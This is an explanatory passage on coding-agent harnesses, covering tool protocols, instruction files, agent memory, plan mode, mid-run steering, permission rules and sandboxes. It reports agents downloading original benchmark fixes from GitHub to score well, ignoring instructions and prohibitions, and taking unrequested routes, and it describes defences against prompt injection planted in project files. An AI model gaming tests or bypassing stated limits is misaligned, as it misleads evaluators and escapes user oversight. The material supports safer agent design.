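Some tools come from outside the harness. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard way for a service to offer its operations to any compatible agent. The user connects the harness to an MCP server, a program that lists its operations, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. The harness sends this list to the model. To open a pull request on GitHub, the model outputs a call to `create_pull_request` with a title and other details. The harness passes the call to the server, which opens the pull request and returns the result. Eight of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues studied support MCP.

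An agent can often do the same work from the command line as through an MCP server. A model that learned GitHub's `gh` program in training can open a pull request by writing `gh pr create` followed by the title, without being given a list of operations. An MCP server's tool list takes up space in every request, and GitHub's server publishes 44 tools. Published estimates suggest that MCP uses about 3 to 35 times as many tokens as the command line.

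*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero et al., 2026) compared the two methods in seven harnesses with five models, though not in every combination. The agent had to find an issue on GitHub, create a branch (a separate line of changes), apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request and report how many files a folder contained. The researchers checked the repository afterwards instead of relying on the agent's report. The table gives the median number of input tokens in completed runs.

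| Harness | Command line only | MCP server connected |
|---|---|---|
| Pi | 14,660 | no MCP support |
| Tau | 16,459 | no MCP support |
| Codex CLI | 82,378 | 1,325,312 |
| Hermes | 83,954 | 70,836 |
| OpenCode | 137,800 | 130,382 |
| Qwen Code | 297,649 | 219,075 |
| Claude Code | 410,797 | 235,892 |

Tau is a small Python harness with a design like Pi's. Each median comes from two to four runs, and the mix of models varies, so the fairest comparison uses the 13 cases in which the same harness and model completed the task both with and without MCP. In those cases, connecting MCP multiplied token use by 0.43 to 29, with a median of 0.93. Most of these ratios could be due to chance, since repeating an identical run typically changed token use by a factor of 1.5, and once by 5.4. The study therefore doesn't settle whether MCP uses more tokens.

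The difference between harnesses is much clearer. With no MCP server connected, the five larger harnesses used 5 to 28 times as many tokens as the two small ones. In the most extreme case, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model completed the task with 17,416 tokens in Tau and 2.4 million in Codex CLI with MCP. These figures come from only one short task, and the larger harnesses carry instructions and tools that a longer job might need. Prices differed less than token counts because 77% to 98% of the input came from the cache.

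A harness can reduce the number of tokens MCP uses by sending full tool descriptions only when the model looks for a tool. Barbaste and colleagues found code for this in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Hermes, but only Hermes did this in the runs by Alier Forment and colleagues. Hermes's MCP runs used about a third as many tokens as those of the other harnesses. That gap may have other causes, because OpenCode, Qwen Code and Claude Code already used more tokens than Hermes without MCP.

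In an earlier version of the experiment, agents had several ways to reach GitHub. Only six of the 21 runs with an MCP server connected used its tools exclusively. Telling the model which method to use made no material difference. Removing the login details for `gh` and leaving only the MCP server's was much more effective. A user who wants an agent to avoid a particular route should therefore remove access to it, since an instruction may not be enough.

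### The same model in different harnesses

Changing the whole harness while keeping the model fixed can make a very large difference to results. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks*, Yin, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran seven agent frameworks with DeepSeek-V3.1 in November 2025. The frameworks' success rates on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 3% to 54%.

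Most of that range comes from whether a framework had tools for producing a valid patch. AgentOrchestra, GPTswarm and OWL lacked them and solved 3%, 5% and 10% of the issues. GPTswarm could clearly make use of the model, since it had the best accuracy at finding security flaws, a task that ends in a written report. The four frameworks with suitable tools reached 49% to 54% at their best. Their costs varied more. Trae repaired 51% of the issues for about $16 in total, while OpenHands repaired 49% for about $54.

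In the best recent test, *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-swe-agent and OpenCode. They also repeated runs without changing anything. The repeats matter because an agent does not solve exactly the same tasks each time. In an earlier study that they cite, ten runs of the same setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points, so a single run in each of two harnesses could easily produce a gap that large by chance.

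The hardest set contained 45 tasks that annotators judged would take a person at least an hour. The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged across runs where there was more than one.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-swe-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23% | 31% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44% | 39% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49% | 49% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46% | 42% | 40% |
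| HY4-Preview | 52% | 56% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52% | 46% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81% | 82% | 84% |

No harness was best for every model. Switching harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as running one harness twice. With only 45 tasks, the comparison would miss a real difference of about 12 points half the time, so Liu and Han ran four of the models on another 447 tasks. Averaged over those models, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

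That is strong evidence that a single shell tool is enough for this kind of work. In the tests by Dan and colleagues, too, Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of the tasks in mini-swe-agent, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra solved in Codex CLI.

Liu and Han found exceptions. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. Its responses sometimes hit the output limit, and OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-swe-agent on the hardest tasks, but less than 2 points higher on the larger set. A harness's effect on one model is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another.

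The harness also matters more when the context window is small. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited the window to 20,480 tokens and compared two versions of one harness. The first sent the full conversation. The second shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the model stalled or repeated work. The second version raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169, and the same changes helped three other models. Most users of leading models have a far larger window, but someone running a small model on their own computer may not.

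Training can also tie a model to its harness. Liu and Han cite work in which models trained on recordings from one harness lost up to 29 points in another. The ordinary models in that study varied far less between harnesses.

Cost is the most persistent difference. In Liu and Han's tests, the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for another. Spending more does not reliably improve results. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a test on terminal tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another, and the lower-scoring harness used about 65 times as many input tokens.

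Older comparisons may also have measured how well agents could look up the answers. In Liu and Han's early runs, which had internet access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the original fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network. Without such a block, a harness could score higher just because its web tools worked better.

When a current leading model does an ordinary repair task, the choice between competent harnesses probably changes the success rate by a few points at most. The choice can matter much more if the model is weak, the context window is small, or the model and harness happen to be a poor match. Since strong models do about as well with very different tools, developers can choose tools that make the agent's actions easy to read and restrict without lowering the success rate much, though these tools may use more tokens.

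## Instruction files, plans, questions and messages during a run

An agent's tools determine what it can do to a project, and users tell it what to do in text. They can write these instructions in a file before any task, while agreeing on a plan, in reply to a question, or in a message during the run. The model can fail to follow them, but some harnesses also enforce part of them in code, and that part is much more dependable.

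### How a harness finds instruction files

Suppose SymPy had an AGENTS.md file in its top folder with the line "run all tests after every change", and another in the `core` folder, where `kernS` is, with the line "run only the tests for this folder". The harness determines which of these files the model receives. The table shows the rules that Barbaste and colleagues found in the July 2026 versions.

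| System | In the prompt from the start | Files in subfolders |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | every AGENTS.md from the project's top folder down to the folder where the user starts the agent | only those on that path |
| Gemini CLI | GEMINI.md files from the user's settings, extensions and the project | added with tool results |
| Mistral Vibe | the user's and the project's AGENTS.md | added when the agent reads a file beneath them |
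| OpenCode | the first it finds of AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and CONTEXT.md | added when the agent reads a file beneath them |
| Hermes | the first it finds of its own file, AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and .cursorrules | added to tool results |

If the user starts Codex CLI in SymPy's top folder, the model never gets the `core` instruction automatically. Starting it in `core` gives the model both the general rule and the `core` instruction, in that order. Codex CLI does not delete the general rule when a more specific one contradicts it, so the model has to choose between them. Mistral Vibe does rank instructions, though only as text in the prompt, with the user's messages above the project's AGENTS.md and the project's AGENTS.md above the user's own.

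Anyone who downloads a project also downloads its instruction files, which a stranger may have written. Hermes scans each file for signs of prompt injection (text planted to redirect the model) and blocks the whole file if it finds any. OpenHands marks text from the repository as untrusted. Gemini CLI loads project files only from folders that the user has marked as trusted. Pi also asks whether the user trusts a project, but it loads the instruction files whatever the answer, so it is safer to read them before starting Pi in an unfamiliar repository.

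### What developers configure

Most developers who configure an agent write only an instruction file. For *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), Galster, Abubakar and colleagues searched 32,564 established open-source projects in February 2026 for the configuration files of five agents: Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI. They found such files in 2,853 projects (about 9%), of which 90.6% had an instruction file. Only 158 had skills, which are folders of instructions that the agent loads when it needs them, and 131 defined their own sub-agents.

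AGENTS.md is becoming the shared format. Claude Code did not read it at the time, and 301 CLAUDE.md files contained little more than a reference to AGENTS.md. This avoids keeping two copies that can become inconsistent.

Instruction files mostly describe how the project works. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey of 2,300 instruction files, of which 69.9% covered implementation details, 62.3% covered build and run commands, and only 14.5% mentioned security.

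### Whether instruction files help

In controlled tests, instruction files have made little difference to whether the agent solves the task. The largest test, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues' *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), used the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written instruction files. Four models worked on the tasks in Claude Code, Codex CLI or Qwen Code, with and without an instruction file.

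Instruction files that the agents generated lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and 2 points on the new tasks. Files written by the projects' developers raised it by 2.4 points. All three differences could easily be due to chance. But the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones, which is a reason not to rely on the file-generating command that many harnesses offer.

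The generated files raised costs by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%, mainly because the agents ran more tests, searched more and read more files. The length of the files explains little of the increase. The developers' files averaged 641 words, or perhaps 850 tokens. Sending that 30 times takes about 25,000 tokens, under 3% of the 930,000 in the earlier example of a 30-step run.

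Many of the instruction files included an overview of the repository, but agents with an overview took about as many steps to reach the first relevant file as agents without one. One model, GPT-5.1 mini, spent steps looking for the instruction file and rereading it, although it was already in the prompt.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, ran Codex CLI on 124 small changes from ten projects. With an AGENTS.md file, the median run was 28.6% shorter and produced 16.6% fewer output tokens, though the median number of input tokens rose slightly. The study did not test whether the changes were correct. Gloaguen and colleagues also used Codex CLI with a version of GPT-5.2, but saw it take more steps with a file.

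The effect probably depends on what the file contains. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex CLI on tasks from three projects. One project, a compiler called opshin, had a 248-word file with a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per task. With the file in its prompt, it did so 2.44 times and finished 23% sooner. On a project with fast tests, that project's file made Claude Code slower.

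The opshin result comes from five tasks and could be chance. Khatri also found no clear effect on correctness, but the test was too small to rule one out. It would have missed even a 30-point difference almost half the time. The near misses are more useful evidence. Agents that almost solved a task had usually made a programming mistake or chosen the wrong design, which no fact about the project would have prevented.

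Adding more kinds of information does not reliably help either. In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) had agents rebuild five small Python libraries from only an AGENTS.md file. They tried all 31 combinations of five kinds of content, and the file with all five was not consistently the best. Together, these tests support using a short file of facts that the agent could not easily discover, such as a slow test suite or an unusual convention.

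### Whether agents follow them

An instruction file can be worth having even if it doesn't help the agent solve more tasks, because a project may need its code written in a certain way. The file serves that purpose if the agent follows the instructions.

Voria and colleagues checked this in real projects. They turned instructions from 621 versions of such files into scripts that could test a commit, and ran the scripts on 6,541 commits made by agents. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but compliance split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and others they almost never followed, depending on both the kind of instruction and the agent. The scripts could check only what is visible in a commit, so they mostly couldn't check instructions such as "run the tests first". The study also had no matching commits made without the file, so agents may have done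 some of these things anyway.

The wording of an instruction makes a surprisingly large difference to whether agents follow it. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to the instruction files for 86 tasks. The agent had to put the comment `# @tracked` under the first line of every Python function it added or changed. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which it did so for every function. The two Claude models ran in Claude Code, and the two open-weight models in Qwen Code.

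| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment…" | 78.0 | 71.6 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2 | 49.4 | 20.4 | 0.8 |
| "If you add or modify a function…" | 64.2 | 35.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| "Never add or modify a function without…" | 70.7 | 17.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Sonnet 5 followed the direct instruction about four times as often as the prohibition, although both state the same rule. Tsuchida and colleagues tried only one sentence of each type, so the exact figures may not hold for other rules. The direct version is still the sensible default, since every model followed it more often than the conditional one. For anyone running a fully open system, the figures for the two open-weight models matter more, and both followed the rule less than 21% of the time with every wording. Those models ran only in Qwen Code,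 so the harness may partly explain the low figures.

Agents have the most trouble with instructions not to act. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested four combinations of agent and model on the rules that some open-source projects set for AI-written contributions. Unless prompted, the agents opened the file containing the rules in only 12 of 347 runs. When the prompt quoted a rule requiring disclosure, two of the models disclosed their use of AI about three-quarters of the time. When it quoted a ban on AI contributions, three of the four combinations refused 0% of the time and the fourth refused 10% of the time. No agent followed a rule to hand the work over.

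One likely reason is that a rule against making a fix conflicts with the user's latest request for one. An instruction file therefore works fairly well for adding a step, such as using a particular tool. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. To enforce a prohibition such as "never touch the release scripts", the user needs a permission rule or a sandbox.

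### Memory the agent writes itself

Some agents also write instructions for their own later sessions. Codex CLI and Gemini CLI do this very differently, according to Barbaste and colleagues.

Codex CLI saves memories automatically. In the background, a model extracts facts that may be useful again from the records of recent sessions, and the harness removes passwords and similar secrets. A sub-agent then merges the new facts into a folder of memory files. It runs in a sandbox without network access and doesn't request approval. Codex CLI adds the stored memories to new sessions, ranked partly by how often earlier sessions used them.

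Gemini CLI has a sub-agent that looks through finished sessions for reusable procedures. It writes its proposed changes as patches to an inbox folder, and they take effect only when the user reviews and applies them with the `/memory` command. During a session, however, the model can bypass the inbox and save a fact by editing GEMINI.md or a private memory file with its ordinary editing tools.

Suppose a user writes "skip the slow tests today", and the model records this as a general preference. In Codex CLI, later sessions could skip those tests without the user having seen the note. The user can find and delete it in the memory folder, but first has to suspect that it exists. In Gemini CLI, a proposal based on the same session would wait in the inbox. That is safer only if the user reads the inbox carefully, and many people probably won't after a few weeks of routine proposals.

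Other harnesses store less in memory. Hermes limits its two memory files to 2,200 and 1,375 characters, which makes them easy to check. OpenHands has the model write lasting facts into AGENTS.md, so the changes appear in the project's diff, where colleagues can object. Pi and mini-swe-agent save no memories of this kind.

### Plan mode

An instruction file applies to every task. For a single task, the user can ask for a plan first and correct it before any code changes. The user can do this in any harness by typing "make a plan and wait", but then the files stay unchanged only if the model complies. In plan mode, the harness also restricts edits.

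In plan mode, Gemini CLI shows the model all its tools but lets it use only the read-only ones. Mistral Vibe once relied on its prompt to enforce this restriction. It now lets the agent write only to a plan file, and when the agent has finished planning, it calls a tool to ask the user to review the plan. OpenCode has two agents, Plan and Build, and only Build may edit files. By July 2026, Claude Code and Codex CLI also had read-only planning.

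An agent restricted to reading cannot run the example from the `kernS` issue or try out a fix, so its diagnosis is untested. It might correctly propose indenting the last line and adding a test for input without spaces, or it might propose a new check at the top of the function that stops the error message but returns the wrong result. Both plans would look reasonable to someone who doesn't know the code.

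Accepting a plan changes what the agent is allowed to do but does not hold it to the plan, which is one more piece of text for the model to follow. If the first fix fails its tests, the agent may try another that the user never saw. If the harness is set to approve edits automatically, accepting the plan is the user's last decision before the files change. Compaction may also remove details of the plan during a long run, but Mistral Vibe keeps a copy on disk that the user can point the agent back to.

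Limits in the plan are therefore more useful if they are easy to check afterwards, such as "change only `kernS` and its test file". The user can compare that with the list of changed files in a few seconds, whereas "keep the change small" is open to interpretation. It is less clear how much planning improves the result. Polandra and colleagues used OpenCode's Plan and Build agents in every run, so their experiment cannot isolate the effect of the plan. It does show that limits stated in words can be weak, since the agents often ignored the five-minute limit for each library.

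### Questions from the agent

A plan shows the user what the agent has assumed, but the user has to notice any wrong assumption. The agent could also ask directly. *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal process for this. When an agent meets an ambiguity or a difficult trade-off, it sends a person a "Consultation Request Pack". The project keeps the answer under version control so that later agents and colleagues can find it. The proposal is a vision for the field, and the paper does not test whether agents would ask at the right moments.

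The usual benchmarks can't answer that, because their creators remove most of the ambiguity. Gloaguen and colleagues found that many issues in smaller projects were too vague to test, and some pull requests had no description at all. They had a model rewrite each task to include the expected behaviour and a precise specification. Lulla and colleagues also generated full task descriptions from the finished changes. These descriptions leave an agent little to ask about, so a high score doesn't show whether it would notice an unclear request.

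Whether a question is worth asking depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, *R* the cost of redoing the work if it is, and *Q* the cost of asking. A question pays off when

*p* × *R* > *Q*.

Suppose that after a wrong guess, the user would spend 15 minutes reviewing the work and starting again. If the user is watching and can answer in one minute, the agent should ask whenever it is more than about 7% likely to be wrong. If the user is at lunch and the run would stop for an hour, the wait would be longer than the time lost to a wrong guess. By this measure, the agent should guess, even if it is probably wrong, and record the guess where the user will see it. If the action is hard to reverse, the agent may still need to wait for an answer, because a wrong guess could take days to fix.

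To answer an unneeded question, the user has to remember what the agent was doing, and after a few such questions may start answering without thinking. The agent can answer many questions itself from the repository. For example, it can find out which inputs make `kernS` crash by running the code. But whether `kernS` should accept a given input or reject it with a clear error may be for the maintainers to decide, and the agent should ask them before writing the fix.

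A user who wants the agent to ask questions should request this in the task itself, for example with "list anything unclear before you edit". Given Yang and colleagues' results, putting a general rule to stop and consult someone in a project file is unlikely to be enough.

### Correcting an agent at step 5

While the agent is working, the user may notice a mistake that didn't come up in the plan or in a question. Suppose the `kernS` repair will take eight model responses, the last of which is the closing message. The fifth contains two tool calls. The first changes how `kernS` treats quoted strings, and the second makes a related edit to another function. As the first edit runs, the user types "don't change how `kernS` handles strings".

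Pi has two queues for messages users send during a run. It delivers a steering message after the current tool calls have finished, and a follow-up message only when the agent would otherwise stop. Hermes inserts the user's message into the last tool result, after a marker meant to distinguish it from instructions planted in a file or web page.

| Rule | When the model receives the correction | What has happened by then |
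|---|---|---|
| Pi, steering | before its sixth response | both edits are in place |
| Hermes | before its sixth response, inside a tool result | both edits are in place |
| Pi, follow-up | after its eighth response | three more responses have built on the edits |
| Hard stop and new message | when the user restarts the agent | one edit, both or part of one may be in place |

Pi's steering queue and Hermes have the same effect on timing. Neither prevents the second edit, so the model has to reverse both edits. They differ in the record they leave, since a Hermes trajectory has the correction in a tool's output.

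The follow-up queue is the wrong place for this message, because the agent would first finish work that it must then undo. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the sixth, seventh and eighth requests send 12,000, 14,000 and 16,000 tokens, or 42,000 in total, for that work. The queue suits additions such as "when you're done, add a line to the changelog", which would only distract the model if they arrived halfway through.

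Steering also has to wait for whatever is running. If step 5 had started a 20-minute test suite, the correction would arrive 20 minutes later. A user who cannot wait needs a hard stop, which ends the run at once but may leave an edit without the matching change elsewhere, or an installation with only some packages replaced. The conversation may also lack a result for the last action, and so not show whether it took effect. OpenHands checks for missing results when it resumes. OpenCode saves the state of the files at the start and end of each step, so the user can return to the start of step 5, but this does not undo anything the agent did outside the project.

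After a hard stop, the user should read the diff first. The next message should include the current state as well as the correction, for example "the edit to `kernS` went through, undo it and leave strings alone".

### Step by step or all at once

All of these channels take up the user's time, and the alternative is to hand over the whole task and look only at the result. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar and colleagues studied how developers divide work with coding agents. According to Dhanorkar and colleagues, the study linked successful results to active, iterative involvement by the developer. They also cite field observations and a survey by Huang and colleagues, in which experienced developers preferred to steer and edit as they went because they found one-shot results unreliable.

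This correlation does not prove that involvement causes success, because developers who know a project well can give better corrections and also write a better first request. Benchmark results suggest that involvement may matter less, since the strong models in the October tests by Dan and colleagues solved almost all of their SWE-bench Pro tasks with no user present.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible if we consider the tasks involved. Benchmark tasks come with a repaired description and tests that define success, while the developers in the field studies were often still deciding what they wanted. For a bug like the one in `kernS`, with an exact error and an existing test suite, it is reasonable to hand over the whole job. If nobody has written down how a new feature should behave, the user will have to decide at some point, and doing so in a plan takes less work than doing so while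 reviewing finished code.

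## Permission rules and sandboxes

Permission rules and sandboxes still apply when the model does not follow an instruction, because the harness or the operating system enforces them after the model makes a request.

A permission rule determines whether the harness runs an action, refuses it or asks the user first. A sandbox limits the files and network addresses that an action can reach, whether or not the harness asked the user. Suppose an agent requests a command that would delete a folder outside the project. If a rule makes the harness ask, the user can refuse, but a user who approves without reading loses the folder. If a sandbox allows writing only inside the project, the operating system blocks the deletion even if nobody notices the mistake. Permission rules are still needed, because the same sandbox would let the agent delete any ordinary file inside the project.

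### Gemini CLI's four approval modes

An approval mode is the simplest kind of rule, since one setting covers the whole session. Barbaste and colleagues found four in the July 2026 version of Gemini CLI:

| Mode | What runs without asking | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | reading and searching | unavailable until the user accepts the plan |
| Default | actions the user has already approved for good | the user can approve once, approve always or reject |
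| Auto-edit | file edits | the harness asks before shell commands and anything else with side effects |
| YOLO ("you only live once") | everything | none left; meant for automated scripts |

In the `kernS` repair, auto-edit mode would write the one-line fix to disk immediately but ask before running the tests. This is reasonable, since a command can do more harm than an edit. But a mode treats all shell commands alike, so on its own it can't let the tests run freely and still make the agent ask before publishing a release.

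### Rules for particular commands

Codex CLI has rules for individual commands. They look like this:

```
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "status"],
    decision = "allow",
    match = ["git status --short"],
    not_match = ["git push"],
)
```

The pattern matches any command that begins with the words `git status`. The decision can be `allow`, `prompt` (ask every time) or `forbidden`. The last two lines are test cases, which Codex checks when it loads the file. If someone later shortens the pattern to `["git"]`, it will also match `git push`, and the second test case will fail before the rule takes effect. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, which describes the feature as experimental, users can also test a whole file of rules against any command with `codex execpolicy check`.

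An OpenCode rule has three parts: an action such as `shell` or `edit`, a pattern for the command or file, and an effect, which is `allow`, `ask` or `deny`. When several rules match, Codex applies the strictest one, while OpenCode applies the last. If a user forbids `git push` and then adds a broader rule below it that allows every git command, Codex still blocks the push but OpenCode allows it. An exception to a broad rule therefore works in OpenCode only if it comes below that rule.

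Agents often put several commands on one line, such as `npm run build && git push`. Codex and OpenCode both parse the line and check each command separately. If a rule forbids the push, neither system runs the line. However, Codex splits only simple chains of plain words. It treats a line containing a variable, a wildcard or a redirection to a file as a single script, so an allow rule for `npm run build` no longer applies. This can confuse users who thought they had already approved the command. By late November 2026, OpenCode had its own parser, which returns an error for any command it can't safely analyse.

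When a user answers "allow always", the harness has to determine how much of the command to keep in the rule. A rule with the exact text of a commit command would rarely match again, because commit messages differ, while a rule with only the first word would allow every git command. OpenCode uses a dictionary of about 130 entries, generated by a language model, to look up how many words to keep. For `git` the number is two, so approving one commit creates the allow rule `git commit *`. For `npm run` it is three, so approving `npm run build` creates `npm run build *`.

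In March, OpenCode kept that answer until the end of the session. By October, according to OpenCode's *Permissions*, it saved the answer for the project until the user removed it, although a saved approval never overrides a `deny` rule in the configuration. The October version also no longer treats the "doom loop" check as a permission.

### Risk ratings

Rules like these depend on someone having thought of the command beforehand. OpenHands can instead rate each action LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH or UNKNOWN, and a separate confirmation policy turns the rating into a decision:

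- `AlwaysConfirm` asks about every action.
- `ConfirmRisky` asks when the rating reaches a threshold, which is HIGH unless the user lowers it. It also asks by default when the rating is UNKNOWN.
- `NeverConfirm` runs everything.

Because the rating and the policy are separate, a user can change how often the agent asks without changing how OpenHands assesses risk. Wang and colleagues suggest relaxing the policy during a session, for example for read-only searches.

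The basic rating comes from the agent's own model, which fills in a risk field when it requests the action. OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation* warns that people can manipulate a model's judgement, and describes two analysers that use fixed rules. One looks for known dangerous commands, and the other for dangerous combinations, such as downloading a file and immediately running it. A third component keeps the highest rating, so a command that the model rates LOW and the rules rate HIGH counts as HIGH. Developers also have to set the policy, because adding an analyser doesn't by itself make the harness ask for confirmation.

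OpenHands' example program shows the user any summary the model wrote, followed by the first 100 characters of the action. The user approves or rejects all pending actions together. If the user rejects them, the program can include a reason, and the agent may try something safer. Developers who build on this example should probably show the full command, because 100 characters may not be enough to judge a long one.

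### Commands that Hermes always refuses

Modes and ratings don't protect a user who has turned approval off. Hermes therefore blocks, in every mode including YOLO mode, commands that match any of twelve patterns, such as deleting the whole file system, formatting a disk or shutting down the computer. It reads the YOLO setting only once, at startup, so that text the agent reads later can't lead it to switch the setting on.

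The list can be absolute because it is short and an ordinary repair never requires formatting a disk. Hermes also checks commands against 47 other patterns, which cover commands that are dangerous but sometimes legitimate. It skips this check when the agent works in a container, unless the container can access a folder on the user's machine.

Claude Code, which is closed-source, does something similar. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a user's deny rules apply in every mode. Claude Code also asks before running a command it recognises as deleting a critical folder, even in the mode that skips other checks, though users can turn this prompt off.

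### One commit and one build in three systems

Suppose an agent working on a website requests `git commit -m "Fix menu"` and then `npm run build`, which runs whatever script the project has named "build". The table uses OpenCode's rules from October and November 2026.

| System and setting | `git commit` | `npm run build` | What a stored "always" covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, base rules | runs | runs | no request, so nothing to store |
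| OpenCode, set to ask before shell commands | asks | asks | `git commit *` and `npm run build *`, in this project |
| Codex CLI, workspace sandbox | asks to run outside the sandbox | runs in the sandbox, and asks if it needs the network | commands with the accepted prefix, in every project and outside the sandbox |
| OpenHands, always confirm | asks | asks | no stored answer |
| OpenHands, confirm risky | asks only if the rating is HIGH or UNKNOWN | same | no stored answer |
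| OpenHands, never confirm | runs | runs | no stored answer |

Surprisingly, Codex asks about the commit. Its workspace sandbox lets commands write to the project folder, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the `.git` folder inside it stays read-only. A commit has to write to `.git`, so it fails in the sandbox, and Codex asks the user whether to run it outside. The build needs no approval as long as it writes only to the project and temporary folders. If it tries to download a font, Codex asks, because network access is off.

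An "always" answer also has a different scope in each system. OpenCode applies it to one project, while Codex writes it to a file in the user's own settings, so it also applies to later runs in other projects. Codex may itself suggest the prefix to allow, and the user should check whether the suggestion is `git commit` or just `git`.

A Codex allow rule also takes the command out of the sandbox. That is the purpose of the rule for the commit, but the build already ran without a prompt, so an allow rule would only remove its protection. In either system, a rule for `npm run build` matches the text of the command, so it covers whatever the script contains when it runs.

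OpenHands would probably run both commands under `ConfirmRisky`, since neither resembles the dangerous commands on its lists. When the model rates the risk, it could rate the same commit differently next time. A user who is tired of answering prompts under `AlwaysConfirm` can't use any of these three policies to exempt only commits. They can switch to one of the other two, or a developer can write a new policy.

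### Containers and operating-system sandboxes

A container gives the agent its own file system and processes, plus access to any folders the user shares. Anything the agent installs or deletes outside those folders affects only the container, which the user can discard. With an operating-system sandbox, the agent runs on the user's own system and can use the tools already installed there, but the system blocks certain reads, writes and connections.

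Codex runs commands in a sandbox. On macOS it uses Seatbelt, which is part of the system. On Linux it uses Bubblewrap, a program that starts each command with a restricted view of the files and network. On Windows it runs commands with reduced privileges. Any program that a command starts inherits the same limits, so a test suite can't write outside the project either.

The workspace sandbox mainly limits writing and network access, and most of the computer's files stay readable. Users who keep passwords in files can block reading as well. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system of permission profiles, still in beta, in which one line makes every `.env` file in the project unreadable. Projects often keep secrets in these files. Gemini CLI addresses part of the same problem by removing variables that look like passwords or access tokens from a command's environment before the command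 runs.

By July 2026, Barbaste and colleagues found the following forms of isolation:

| System | Isolation available |
|---|---|
| Codex CLI | operating-system sandbox on Linux, macOS and Windows |
| Gemini CLI | the same, plus containers on Linux |
| Claude Code (closed) | optional operating-system sandbox |
| OpenHands | optional containers or remote machines |
| mini-swe-agent | optional containers or Bubblewrap |
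| Hermes | optional containers or remote machines, nothing when it runs locally |
| Pi | none built in, available through extensions |
| OpenCode, Aider, Mistral Vibe, OpenClaw | none |

In OpenCode's source code, "sandbox" refers to separate working copies of a repository, which keep changes apart but don't limit what a command can reach. Users of any system in the last row can still run the whole agent in a container they set up themselves.

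Large projects don't necessarily include a sandbox. Hermes has about 642,000 lines of code and OpenCode about 578,000, and neither includes operating-system isolation. Hermes's developers focused instead on scanning text for planted instructions, and OpenCode's on parsing commands.

### What a sandbox saves and what it costs

The main day-to-day benefit for users is fewer interruptions. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the agent can read files, make edits and run routine commands within the sandbox's limits without asking each time. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut approval requests by 84% in its own use of Claude Code. That figure is now mainly of historical interest, since it comes from one company's staff and an early version of the feature. It also measures requests rather than mistakes, so it doesn't show whether users answered the remaining requests more carefully.

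Codex's sandbox works immediately on macOS, but Linux users should first install Bubblewrap, and some Linux distributions also require a change to a system security setting. The Linux sandbox may fail inside a Docker container because Docker can block the operations it needs. In that case, OpenAI advises users to rely on the container for isolation and turn off Codex's sandbox. A malicious project could then access anything in the container, including the user's Codex login, so OpenAI recommends this only for repositories the user trusts.

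Sandboxes also block legitimate work. With the network off, an agent can't download a missing package without approval, and every commit needs approval too. Users can reduce approval requests by allowing particular commands or web addresses, but each exception weakens the protection. Allowing a single address, such as the site that hosts the project's packages, weakens it much less than allowing full network access.

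Making containers compulsory caused further problems in OpenHands. In the first version, the agent ran in one process and its tools in a Docker container, and if either crashed while the other continued, the session could become corrupted. Users who wanted to run tools directly on their own machine needed special versions of those tools. Wang and colleagues made isolation optional in the redesign and ran both versions side by side for real users for 15 days. Errors caused by the system fell from 78 to 30 per 1,000 conversations.

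The largest group of those errors, 43 per 1,000, came from failed logins between the agent's process and the process that ran its tools. About 19 more per 1,000 came from tools that weren't ready in time, so containers themselves did not cause most of the errors. The new version can still run in a container, but it keeps the agent and the tools together inside it. The errors resulted from where the system was divided and give no reason to abandon isolation.

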